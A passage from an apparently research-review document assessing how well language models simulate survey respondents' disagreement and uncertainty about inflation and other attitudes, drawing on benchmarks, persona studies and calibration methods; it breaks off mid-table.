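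*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) audited fourteen decision models by giving them the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and having them predict each employee's ratings of 68 statements about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The ratings aren't economic expectations. The employees also gave a single rating per statement without saying how sure they were, so the models' probabilities can only express uncertainty about which rating a person will choose.

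The audit measures the width of these forecasts by their entropy,

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

where *p_k* is the probability of rating *k*. Entropy is zero when one rating has all the probability and rises as the probabilities become more even. The ratings of 163 other employees had an average entropy of 1.36, equivalent to an even spread over about 3.9 ratings. For the decision models, the median was 1.37. Anyone who read these forecasts as personal doubt would conclude that each employee was as unsure as the whole workforce was divided.

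The forecasts were also poor predictions of what each employee answered. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored them with the ranked probability score,

RPS = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_k (P_k − O_k)²,

where *K* is the number of points on the scale, *P_k* is the forecast probability of a rating of *k* or lower, and *O_k* is 1 if the actual rating was *k* or lower and 0 if it was higher. A lower score is better. As a reference, they gave every employee the same forecast, the share of the 163 other employees who chose each rating. All fourteen models did worse than this reference, by 6% to 55%.

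The profiles contained little information that could have improved the forecasts, since a regression trained on the other employees' profiles and answers beat the reference by only 1.0%. Most of the models' loss came from getting the average distribution wrong. Several models' forecasts also differed more from person to person than the profiles justified.

Repeated answers from ordinary text-writing models failed in the opposite way. The researchers asked each of 31 such models 20 times for the answers of up to 30 employees. The median entropy of the repeated answers was 0.32, equivalent to about 1.4 ratings. Six decision models gave wide forecasts but returned exactly the same probabilities when the researchers sent 20 profiles again. How much a model's answers change between runs is therefore a poor guide to the model's own uncertainty about a person, and an even poorer one to how unsure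 that person is.

Drawing one rating at random from each decision model's probabilities produced a realistic overall distribution. But it weakened the pattern of correlations between a person's answers to different statements, by more than half for seven of the fourteen models. Raising the temperature of GPT-3.5 had a similar drawback in the Bank of England study.

The audit also covers newer models, which are mostly missing from the inflation studies. Among text-writing models, the median SD ratio was 0.46 for 11 recent releases and 0.56 for 36 older ones. The difference is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so it isn't firm evidence of a decline, but there is no sign of improvement.

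### How people report probabilities

People's density forecasts are much coarser than the survey format allows. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, studied the inflation density forecasts of 2,972 German households in the Bundesbank's July 2024 survey. Of these households, 92% gave all their probabilities in multiples of five, and 71% in multiples of ten. About 30% either put 100% on a single range or split the probability evenly between two.

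A model can lose accuracy just by giving a smoother answer. Suppose a person puts 50% on each of two neighbouring ranges, and the model gives those ranges 45% each and the ranges on either side 5% each. The model's answer has the right centre and nearly the right width, but its total variation distance from the person's answer is 0.10.

Households that round more tend to give wider densities, but people often round for reasons other than uncertainty. Among German respondents who explained their rounding, 14% said they were uncertain about the answer, 41% said the rounded figures were their actual expectations, and 24% said they wanted to simplify. Dovern and Glas found no significant difference in density width between people who rounded because they were uncertain and people who rounded for other reasons.

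Answers of 50% are particularly hard to interpret. Some people who answer 50% believe the event is as likely as not, while others may have no idea how likely it is. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) reviews this hypothesis and a related one, that people form a vague range of possible probabilities and then report whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the most likely value.

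Giustinelli and colleagues used data from 2002 to 2014 from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people. About half the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less overall. The researchers propose treating each answer as an interval whose width depends on how that person usually rounds. If someone always answers in multiples of ten, an answer of 30% would then mean anything from 25% to 35%.

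People also repeat themselves from one month to the next. In the German survey, between 16% and 25% of respondents gave densities with exactly the same standard deviation in two consecutive months, depending on the months and on why they rounded. One SCE respondent in Huang and colleagues, a 40-year-old with a high-school education and a low numeracy score, gave a 50% chance of losing their job within a year, 49% of leaving it voluntarily and 49% of finding another within three months if they lost it. A month later the answers were 50%, 51% and 50%. Three nearly identical answers to such different questions look more like a way of saying "I don't know" than like considered judgements.

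### Predicting the next month's answer

HouseholdBench is the broadest test of whether language models can predict such answers. Huang and colleagues built it from six American sources: the SCE, the Michigan survey, the census, the Consumer Expenditure Survey, the Current Population Survey and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. In 18 of its 32 tasks, the model predicts a number, such as household spending; in nine, a category, such as employment status; and in five, a probability. Each prompt describes a household, usually including its past answers or behaviour, and recent economic conditions. Some also add a policy change or other shock, such as a tax rebate or a job loss.

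The researchers tested 13 language models on up to 200 observations per task and compared them with two simpler methods. The first, a no-change rule, usually predicts that a household will repeat its last answer. In the policy tasks, it predicts no response to the change. The second is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers trained it separately on each task's data.

Most of the language models beat the no-change rule on numbers and categories. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of them, had a numerical error 12% below the rule's, and XGBoost's was 19% below. Numerical accuracy didn't fall noticeably on data released after the models' training ended, so the models probably weren't recalling individual survey records.

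The models still made large systematic errors. When the SCE asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income people would spend or donate, the median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. The models also chose the most common category too often. In one task, only half of the unemployed people were still unemployed a month later, but these three models predicted that 94% to 100% would be.

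None of the models beat the no-change rule on probabilities. All five probability tasks use the SCE. In the task closest to individual uncertainty about the economy, the models predict five answers per person. Two are density forecasts of inflation, for the next 12 months and for the 12-month period two to three years ahead. The other three are the chances that unemployment, savings rates and share prices will be higher in a year. The prompt includes the person's five answers from the month before.

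The table gives the average total variation distance across all five probability tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, by training it further on household data.

| Method | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.139 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.139 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.139 |
| XGBoost | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.229 |
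| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.164 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, average of 16 predictions | 0.148 |

The standard errors are about 0.005 for most models, so the differences among the leading methods are too small to rank them. A distance of 0.139 means about 14 percentage points of probability are in the wrong place. Since no model improved on the no-change rule, the rule's average distance must be about 0.139 or lower.

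These averages mostly concern yes-or-no events. The five tasks ask for 12 answers, and only the two inflation questions produce a density. Huang and colleagues chart each question's results as differences from the no-change rule, but don't give a separate overall score for the inflation densities. The averages therefore can't show how well any model predicts the width of a person's inflation forecast.

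### Why the no-change rule is hard to beat

In the four probability tasks without a policy change, 26.9% of people's answers exactly repeated those from the month before. The no-change rule predicts all of these correctly, while a model that adjusts every answer even slightly gets each of them slightly wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 predicted changed answers better than the rule did, but their errors on repeated answers outweighed this advantage, so the rule was more accurate overall.

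For a yes-or-no event, the total variation distance is the difference between the predicted and the stated chance. The prediction with the smallest expected error is the median of the answers the person might give. If a person has a 26.9% chance of exactly repeating last month's answer, that answer remains the median unless the chance of a change in one direction is above 50%. A model should therefore predict a different answer only if a change would have more than about a 68% chance (50/73.1) of going in a particular direction. This requires information about the direction of change, not just the fact that people's views often change.

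The rule can be far off, as it is for the 66-year-old graduate. A month before giving the density described earlier, the graduate put 50% on inflation of 2 to 4%, 25% on 4 to 8%, 15% on 8 to 12% and 10% on 12% or more. The middle half of this first density covered 5 percentage points, so the graduate's uncertainty fell by almost half in a month. The rule's distance from the later answer is 0.55, compared with an average of only 0.01 for the 40-year-old's three answers about work.

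Copying a person's previous answer is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't require understanding why the person is unsure. A model could match this no-change rule in every task and still be unable to produce a realistic density from a demographic profile. This limitation matters because most synthetic respondents have no previous answer to copy.

Total variation distance also doesn't show whether a model is too certain or not certain enough. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that inflation will be 2 to 4% and a 10% chance to each neighbouring range. A model that puts 100% on the middle range is too certain, and one that puts 60% there and 20% on either side is not certain enough, but both have a distance of 0.20. To test individual uncertainty, researchers would also have to compare the widths of the predicted and actual densities.

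### What fine-tuning and averaging improve

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 100,000 examples from the 18 tasks that didn't involve a policy change or other shock. On the four probability tasks among them, the distance between the model's answers and people's fell from 0.25 to 0.16. Averaging 16 predictions for each person reduced the distance to 0.15, about the same as for the best proprietary models.

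The gain didn't carry over to the one probability task left out of training, which asked homeowners how likely they would be to move within three years if they could keep their current mortgage rate. Fine-tuning increased the distance from 0.15 to 0.17, and averaging 16 predictions lowered it only to 0.16. One task is weak evidence, but the result suggests the model may have learned how people answer particular questions more than how unsure they are in general.

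A second version of the training, which added a penalty that grows with the gap between the predicted and correct numbers, did slightly better. Ordinary training treats the digits in a number as unrelated labels, so if the correct answer is 50%, it doesn't penalise a prediction of 90% more than one of 40% for being further away. With the added penalty, a single prediction had a distance of 0.15 on the four training tasks and 0.14 on the mortgage task.

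Averaging can reduce the distance while making the simulated person's uncertainty less realistic. If the 16 predicted densities have different centres, their average is wider than the typical density, by the law of total variance. The extra width comes from differences between the model's predictions, not from the person's doubt. The averaged density can therefore be the best forecast of someone's answer and still show more uncertainty than the model typically predicts for that person.

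### Which groups are less certain

In the Bundesbank's survey, women tend to give wider probability distributions for inflation than men, and people with higher incomes or more education tend to give narrower ones. No one appears to have published a test of whether language models reproduce these differences. Huang and colleagues report results by model, topic and type of answer, but not by demographic group. Zarifhonarvar collected probability distributions from language models given demographic personas, but did not compare their widths with those of people's distributions.

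Breaking down the HouseholdBench scores by group wouldn't show whether models can reproduce group differences in uncertainty, because the prompts contain each person's previous density, which a model could copy. A proper test would leave out all previous answers, ask for probabilities for the same ten inflation ranges as the SCE, and compare the average width of individual densities in each group. The SCE inflation prompts give age, education, income, region and numeracy, but researchers would have to add sex to compare women and men.

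Such a test would also have to account for differences in how people use the response format. German respondents who rounded because they weren't familiar with the concept of probability gave densities with a standard deviation 0.40 points above the average for all those who explained their rounding. The average standard deviation in the full sample was 1.64 points. Comparing people with the same numeracy score would reduce the risk of mistaking trouble with the question for uncertainty about inflation.

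A model might treat disagreement within a group as its members' own uncertainty. The most useful comparison would be between a group whose members disagree widely but are each fairly certain and a group whose members give similar forecasts but are each very unsure. A model that reproduces individual uncertainty would give wider densities to the second group, while one that treats disagreement as uncertainty would do the reverse.

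## Whether more information about each person restores the variety

Synthetic respondents might disagree so little because short prompts give the model only each person's age, sex, income and education. If so, fuller descriptions of each person should restore the disagreement. Adding a person's earlier answers to the same question widens the spread a great deal, but adding answers to other questions helps less reliably.

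### How much a profile can explain

People with the same profile disagree, which limits how much variety a profile can produce. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit in ten datasets where people rated texts, such as the toxicity of a tweet or the politeness of an email. They used regressions to predict each rating from facts about the rater, allowing for differences between the texts. These facts explained 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance, even though some datasets recorded attitudes as well as demographics.

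Rillo's figure of 4.1% for inflation forecasts is in the same range as that for tweet ratings, although rating a tweet is not forecasting. Votes are much easier to predict. In the 2012 American presidential election, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance. Hu and Collier attribute this high share to political polarisation.

If a model gives each profile the average answer of the people who fit it, then

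SD ratio = √R²,

where R² is the share of human variance that the profile explains. The ratio would be 0.20 for inflation forecasts, at most 0.33 for the text ratings and 0.85 for the vote. The same method would therefore look badly compressed on inflation and nearly realistic on voting. This may be one reason why persona prompts had their early success with political surveys.

A model can exceed this limit only by adding variety that the profile doesn't determine. It can vary its answers at random, as GPT-3.5 did at a high temperature, or exaggerate the differences between profiles, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on European attitudes. Neither method reproduces which people actually disagree with each other.

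### Earlier answers to the same question

Telling a model how the same person had answered before restored the most disagreement. *CFOs Meet LLMs* used GPT-5.4 to simulate 6,075 survey responses that finance chiefs of public companies gave between 2002 and 2025. The survey's 100-point score for optimism about the US economy is close to an expectation but isn't a forecast of a specific quantity.

Each prompt included the survey date and up to 12 details about the person and the company, such as industry, revenue and number of employees. The model could also search the web, but was instructed to use only information from before that date. If the person had taken part during the previous three years, the prompt listed their scores from that period (55, 58 and 60 in one sample prompt), the average of those scores and the model's own earlier predictions for that person. It also included an instruction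 to treat this history as a strong guide.

Within a typical quarter, the SD ratio was 0.75 overall. It was 0.90 for people whose past answers were in the prompt, but only 0.26 for first-time respondents, even though the model had their company details and could search the web.

The result for first-time respondents supports the view that a simulated population is one respondent repeated. With all quarters pooled, the paper's regression for this group implies an SD ratio of about 0.86. The model gave different people in the same quarter similar scores, so most of the variation in their synthetic scores must have come from changes in its assessment of the economy from quarter to quarter.

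The ratios of 0.26 and 0.90 come from different people, so the gap between them may partly reflect other differences between newcomers and returning respondents. A second test avoids this problem by repeating the predictions for the same 3,594 responses with parts of the prompt removed.

| Information in the prompt | Variance in real scores explained |
|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
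| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

Earlier answers clearly matter most for accuracy, but the paper doesn't report the spread for these six prompts. The finding also doesn't depend on one model, since Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, explained 26.3% of the variance in the full sample without web search, compared with 26.9% for GPT-5.4.

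The model did more than copy each person's latest answer. *CFOs Meet LLMs* compared real and synthetic scores while holding fixed the person's answer from the previous quarter, the company's average and the average for the quarter. A synthetic score 10 points higher was still associated with a real score about 3 points higher. This may not hold for households' probabilities, since none of the models that Huang and colleagues tested predicted them better than the no-change rule.

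Copying alone could still produce a realistic spread. Suppose each answer combines a lasting personal outlook with a fluctuation that is independent each time, and that the outlook accounts for a share ρ of the variance. If a simple rule predicts each person's next answer by averaging their last *k* answers, then

SD ratio = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) and correlation = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The table uses ρ = 0.4, which is roughly in line with Rillo's results for inflation forecasts in the SCE.

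| Earlier answers averaged | SD ratio | Correlation with the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Using one of each person's past answers as the prediction reproduces human disagreement exactly, without a language model. Averaging more of each person's answers predicts people better but narrows the spread, because the fluctuations cancel out. The SD ratio of 0.90 therefore shows that the simulation preserved the variety in people's past answers, not that the model could have produced it. The ratio of 0.26 for first-time respondents suggests that the model couldn't.

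### Answers to other questions

Researchers often want to ask a question that a person has never answered. The prompt can then include only the person's answers to other questions, and the results are more mixed.

The evidence closest to economic expectations concerns retirement. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain who had taken part in a large European survey of ageing. One set of personas included seven demographic details about each person, and the other added that person's answers to about 175 survey questions. Two of the test questions asked about expectations, namely the chances of living to a given age and of working full-time after 63.

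The table compares both sets of personas with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The researchers trained the forest on other respondents' answers to the same question. Total variation distance here measures the difference between the overall distributions of answers across people.

| Question and method | Correlation with the person's answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
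| **Living to a given age** | | |
| Demographics | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| About 175 answers | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| **Working full-time after 63** | | |
| Demographics | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| About 175 answers | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Random forest | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The extra answers helped much more with the question about work than with the one about life expectancy. People tended to give either a low or a high chance of working after 63. The demographic personas clustered in the middle, while the personas with extra answers came closer to reproducing the two groups. The random forest, which optimizes for the best single guess, predicted individuals best but gave the least realistic distribution. For life expectancy, the extra answers hardly changed the distribution, and both sets of personas were too optimistic.

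Garzón and colleagues removed only the target question from each prompt, so closely related questions could remain. The gains may be smaller in surveys with no similar questions.

The study also tested arithmetic by asking how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10% interest. The demographic personas gave the right answer, €2,420, almost every time, while many real respondents got it wrong or didn't know. The fuller personas also outperformed the real respondents, but by less. Such mistakes are one reason people disagree about inflation, so a persona that never makes them is missing a source of that disagreement.

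*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) found almost no compression, even with short prompts. It used three open-weight models to simulate 500 members of a long-running German household panel. The shortest prompts gave 38 background facts per person, and longer ones added up to 728 of the person's other answers. The models were then tested on 183 questions left out of the prompts. The average SD ratio was 0.98 with the background facts alone and 1.09 with everything included.

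The choice of test questions probably explains part of this result. Many of them concerned work, housing, income or migration, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A person's job and education predict their income better than they predict their inflation forecast. The SD ratio is also an average across questions, so too much variation on some questions can offset too little on others.

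With only the background facts, the spread of the synthetic answers was already realistic, but their correlation with the real answers was only between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the model and prompt design. At a correlation of 0.3, differences between the real people account for only 9% of the variance in the models' answers. With all the extra answers, the correlation rose to between 0.45 and 0.59.

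The amount of information mattered more than how Kinzinger and Hartmann selected it. Adding questions at random worked about as well as starting with those on which people differed most. Summaries lost some useful detail. For example, one participant said that a statement about getting annoyed when others take their attention away did "not apply at all", the lowest of six options, which the summary reduced to not getting annoyed. Giving the models the original answers made their predictions more accurate on average but didn't widen their spread.

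### Why general descriptions miss particular opinions

Ahn and colleagues suggest that long descriptions have limited value because they can miss people's views on particular questions. Of the stable 61% of the variance in people's repeated answers, they attributed 54.8 percentage points to lasting views on particular questions and 6.4 to a general tendency to give high or low answers. A general description of someone who likes jazz and dislikes coriander, for example, may contain no clue to either preference.

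GPT-4.1-mini's answers captured about a tenth of people's lasting views on particular questions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58%. The model did much better when the information it had about a person was related to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the part of these views it captured accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. People's views were about equally stable in both sets.

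In a related dataset, Ahn and colleagues compared personas of different lengths. GPT-4.1's answers explained 0.1% of the variance around the question averages with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier surveys. Even the full record left nearly all of the variance unexplained.

This is partly due to the model, which didn't use all the relevant information in the records. A regression on the same records explained 9.0% of the variance in this dataset. In the dataset where people had answered twice, it explained 15.4%, against 5.3% for the language model. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the target question. But even 15.4% is far below the 61% that a perfect predictor could reach, so the records were also missing most of the relevant information. Thin prompts are therefore only part of the explanation.

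Training can also restore the spread of a model's answers without reproducing people's actual opinions. When researchers trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its median SD ratio on new questions rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but the variance it captured through people's views on particular questions fell from 4.3 points to 1.7.

### Which details to include

If relevance matters more than length, a few well-chosen details might do as well as hundreds. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing five details for each question. They used four American and German social surveys and six models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In some tests the model chose the details from a list of survey questions, and in others the researchers chose those that best predicted people's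 answers in the survey data.

The choices based on survey data produced more realistic distributions than the models' own choices. The models were also inconsistent, and even the largest Llama model picked its most frequent choice for a question in only 58% of runs on average. Personas helped most on questions that divided people. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model can do well by giving it too, and extra details may lead the model to a different one.

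These results may not carry over to inflation surveys. Households disagree widely about inflation, but a detail about a person is useful only if it is also related to their forecast, and standard demographics are only weakly related to it. Beliefs about recent price rises or government spending may work better. To find out which ones do, researchers need a survey that has already asked people for both those beliefs and their forecasts.

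A detail that works with one model may not work the same way with another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one persona attribute at a time and measured how the model's preference between two answers, A and B, shifted:

effect = log(p_A / p_B) with one value − log(p_A / p_B) with another.

The researchers measured the effects of 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, each a model before and after additional training. If describing someone as comfortable with risk instead of cautious raises the probability of A from 50% to 73%, the effect is about 1. In one pair, the first stage of the additional training strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender across all three types of question.

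Zhou and colleagues tested whether the pattern of changes in one pair could predict the changes in another. In 40 of 42 comparisons, these predictions were less accurate than assuming that training had multiplied every effect by the same number. A more flexible version avoided most of these losses but gave no significant benefit. Rewording the prompt made old measurements less useful, but changing the examples or the country often didn't.

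In a separate comparison with survey data, the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas sometimes matched people less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage but didn't correct the order of the groups. All these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent. Still, a researcher who changes the model or rewords the prompt can't assume that an earlier check against human answers remains valid.

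### The cost of past answers

A model given people's past answers starts with real human disagreement, which it would have to generate itself from a demographic profile. This is why simulated answers for finance chiefs who had responded before could vary realistically, while those for newcomers to the same survey looked almost identical. The method therefore needs the survey it was meant to replace. *CFOs Meet LLMs* acknowledges that its predictions would probably get worse if executives stopped answering, and that predictions for many new companies might be unreliable.

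The problem would be greater for household inflation expectations, because SCE respondents leave the panel after at most a year. A simulation that relied on their past answers would require continually interviewing new people. Using answers to other questions would still require extensive interviewing, since 175 or 728 answers per person is far more than a typical poll collects. Such detailed records also limit the choice of model. Data-protection terms prevented Garzón and colleagues, as well as Kinzinger and Hartmann, from using commercial models hosted by outside companies.

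Past answers also go out of date. The share of SCE respondents expecting deflation three years ahead nearly tripled in 2021 and 2022. A simulation based on answers from early 2021 would have started with too few of these respondents, and the model would have had to predict who would change their mind. It could have produced a realistic spread of answers while assigning the unusual views to the wrong people.

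None of these studies measures how quickly past answers become less useful after interviews stop. Researchers could use the SCE to test this over periods of up to about eleven months. They could give a model only answers that are at least three, six or nine months old, then compare its predictions with a rule that repeats those answers. If the model's advantage over the rule grew as the answers aged, the model would be adding something that the old survey didn't contain. If the model did no better than the rule, the simulation would only be copying the disagreement in the last survey.

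## Whether asking for distributions, training or correction solves the problem

A model that gives nearly every persona the same answer may still have learned how a population divides on the question. If so, researchers might recover the disagreement without collecting each person's past answers. They could ask the model for the whole distribution, train it to produce realistic distributions, or correct its output with a small number of human answers. Nearly all tests of these methods have used questions about attitudes rather than expectations.

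### Describing a group instead of simulating its members

In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o-mini and a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. They chose 84 policy questions and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, giving 1,680 combinations of question and group. For each combination, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group. Separately, they asked it what share of the group would choose each option.

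The described distribution had a more accurate average than the simulated answers in 72.7% of combinations and a more accurate shape, measured by Wasserstein distance, in 77.3%. Its standard deviation was too large by 0.042 on average, while the simulated answers' was too small by 0.423. In many combinations, all 20 simulated members chose the same option. These identical answers were occasionally more accurate than the described distribution, because the model tended to describe too much disagreement in nearly unanimous groups.

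The comparison put simulation at a disadvantage, since the 20 members of a group all had the same three traits. But simulation was also less accurate than direct description when the personas varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 100 personas with six traits each. The total variation distance from people's answers was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 when the model described the distribution in a single response. Giving the personas the traits of actual respondents made no significant difference.

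Jang and colleagues also put the same question to the same persona 50 times. In 57% of cases, the answer never changed. A real person might be just as consistent, but a six-trait profile fits many people who disagree with one another.

The problem also appears without personas. Told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 runs, although it could state the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. A higher temperature can't repair this. On some of these tasks, the scores of the two likeliest answers differed by more than 14, and turning a difference of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of

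T = 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 17,

while the software allows at most 2.

The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make the problem worse. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In one family of open models, the average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of this training. In another family, extra training on computer code, without instructions, caused no such rise.

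*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The questions ask for opinions, not forecasts. Five of the six groups were political or religious, and the sixth was people with high incomes. When simulating individuals, each of the three base models came closer to people's answers than its assistant version did. Differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the assistants'. When asked for a whole distribution, the assistants usually did better than the base models.

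Base models are still not accurate simulators. Their average total variation distance was 0.25 to 0.27, while dividing people evenly among the four options would score 0.27. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on describing distributions, scored 0.14. Whether describing distributions works better than simulating them also depends on the model's training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that it did for most general-purpose models but not for models trained on records of human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating distributions and last at describing them.

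Asking a model to describe a group's answers can therefore improve estimates of the group's average and of the disagreement within it. It can also show differences between groups if researchers ask about each group separately. It is less clear whether it can show how much more some groups disagree internally than others, because Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini exaggerated disagreement most among liberals and least among very conservative people. These descriptions also give no information about how unsure each person is. This is easy to overlook for inflation, because ten percentages could represent either the distribution of a group's forecasts or one member's uncertainty.

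Some uses require an answer from each simulated person. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance between simulated and real answers from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans also correlated more strongly with the real ones (0.68, up from 0.57), so the extra variation wasn't pure noise.

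Training can also teach a model to draw answers from a distribution stated in the prompt. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small model answer each prompt many times and rewarded each answer *x* by

A = 2(q(x) − p(x)),

where *q(x)* is the target share of that answer and *p(x)* is its share among the model's other attempts. If B should make up 30% of answers but makes up only 10% of the other attempts, an answer of B earns 0.4, which encourages the model to produce more of them. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%. However, someone must first supply the right distribution, and ordinary software can already draw from a known distribution exactly. The method is more useful when simulated people also have to explain their answers or respond to follow-up questions.

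### Group identity that a model contains but barely uses

A model's internal activity may contain information about demographic groups that hardly affects its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested this in Mistral-7B, a small open model. The study covered 169 groups, each defined by two traits, such as age and political party. Robbani measured how much each pair of groups differed in Pew surveys, then how much the model's internal activity differed when the prompt described those groups.

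The two sets of distances matched best in some of the model's attention heads, which are small components that pass information between words. The rank correlation reached 0.63 after correcting for picking the best of 1,024 heads. It was much weaker for groups defined by race and religion.

The identity given in the prompt had little effect on the answers. When Robbani replaced the entire identity, the predicted distribution moved only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but changing the persona moved the prediction by 1.7 points.

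Robbani also copied the model's internal activity from one group's prompt into another's to see whether the answers would shift toward the first group's. The effect was clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology, which the model represented less accurately than most. An accurate internal representation of a group therefore didn't mean that the model used it to answer.

Robbani fitted a simple formula to predict each group's answers from the activity of one attention head, which helped only partly. The formula's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers, but averaging other groups' real answers to the same question was more accurate still. The formula also recovered almost none of the groups' ranking on individual questions. The model had learned which groups tend to resemble each other, but what it had learned wasn't precise enough to show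 how they differ on a particular question.

These results come from one small model, and personas had too large an effect on the two newer assistants that Suchecki and Florès tested. Models may miss some differences between groups because they don't use information they have, but that can't explain why they exaggerate others.

### Training on human distributions

Training on survey data can teach a model to give several answers realistic probabilities instead of choosing one. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Pew questions by minimising

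L = −Σ_k p_k log q_k,

where *p_k* is the share of people who chose answer *k* and *q_k* is the model's probability for it. In one question about education spending, 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% an important but lesser one, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said the government should not increase it. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal these shares. Training on the most common answer alone would instead push 54% towards 100%.

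The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions only reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Training on one topic almost always improved results on the others, with some of the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. However, training made the model worse at answering general-knowledge questions. Jo trained the model on distributions for the whole population, so the study doesn't show whether the method preserves differences between groups.

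Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, left the models unchanged and corrected their output. They fitted a regression *f* that converts the share a model gives an answer into the share people give it, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%:

corrected share of k = f(q_k) / Σ_j f(q_j).

The correction was tested with 15 models on questions about health, public opinion and values that had not been used to fit the regression. It raised alignment scores by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and often needed only one to ten example distributions. Among the main models, the gain was around 20 points when the distribution came from repeated single answers, but only about 5 when the model had described the distribution itself. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spreading out answers that were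 too concentrated.

In some cases, the regression may barely have used the model's answers. On the World Values Survey without demographic prompts, nine of the 15 corrected results for the five main models scored exactly 80.3, even though they came from different models and methods. The most likely explanation is that the regression returned nearly the same distribution each time.

The correction improved results for some groups and worsened them for others. Averaged over the five main models, the score for described distributions rose from 70 to 81 for Central Africa but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand. The researchers used the same groups for fitting and testing, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a new group. Because *f* is the same for everyone, it also can't create a difference between two groups for which the model gives identical answers.

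Training on one set of survey questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on 3,229 Pew questions with answer distributions for 22 groups. The models missed the average answer by 45% on a question about living standards and by 33% on one about the Supreme Court. For daily calorie intake, which required the models to list foods and amounts instead of choosing an option, the error was 181%. Household inflation forecasts may pose a similar problem, because people can type in any number.

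The best evidence on expectations comes from HouseholdBench, in which Huang and colleagues trained a small model on household data. Training improved the model's probability predictions, but the prompts included each person's earlier answers. The methods tested by Jo and by Kambhatla and colleagues bring averages and overall disagreement closer to the real values. However, neither study measured individual uncertainty or compared the sizes of group gaps or differences in spread with the real ones.

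### Widening answers without moving the average

Raising the temperature widens a distribution but usually moves its average towards the middle of the scale. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, offer a correction that avoids this. They change each persona's probabilities *p_k* to

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) exp(β r_k),

where *r_k* is the number of the answer on the scale. A temperature *T* above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and β tilts them just enough to restore the original average. The invented example below uses a temperature of 2.

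| Answer | Original | Temperature only | Average preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
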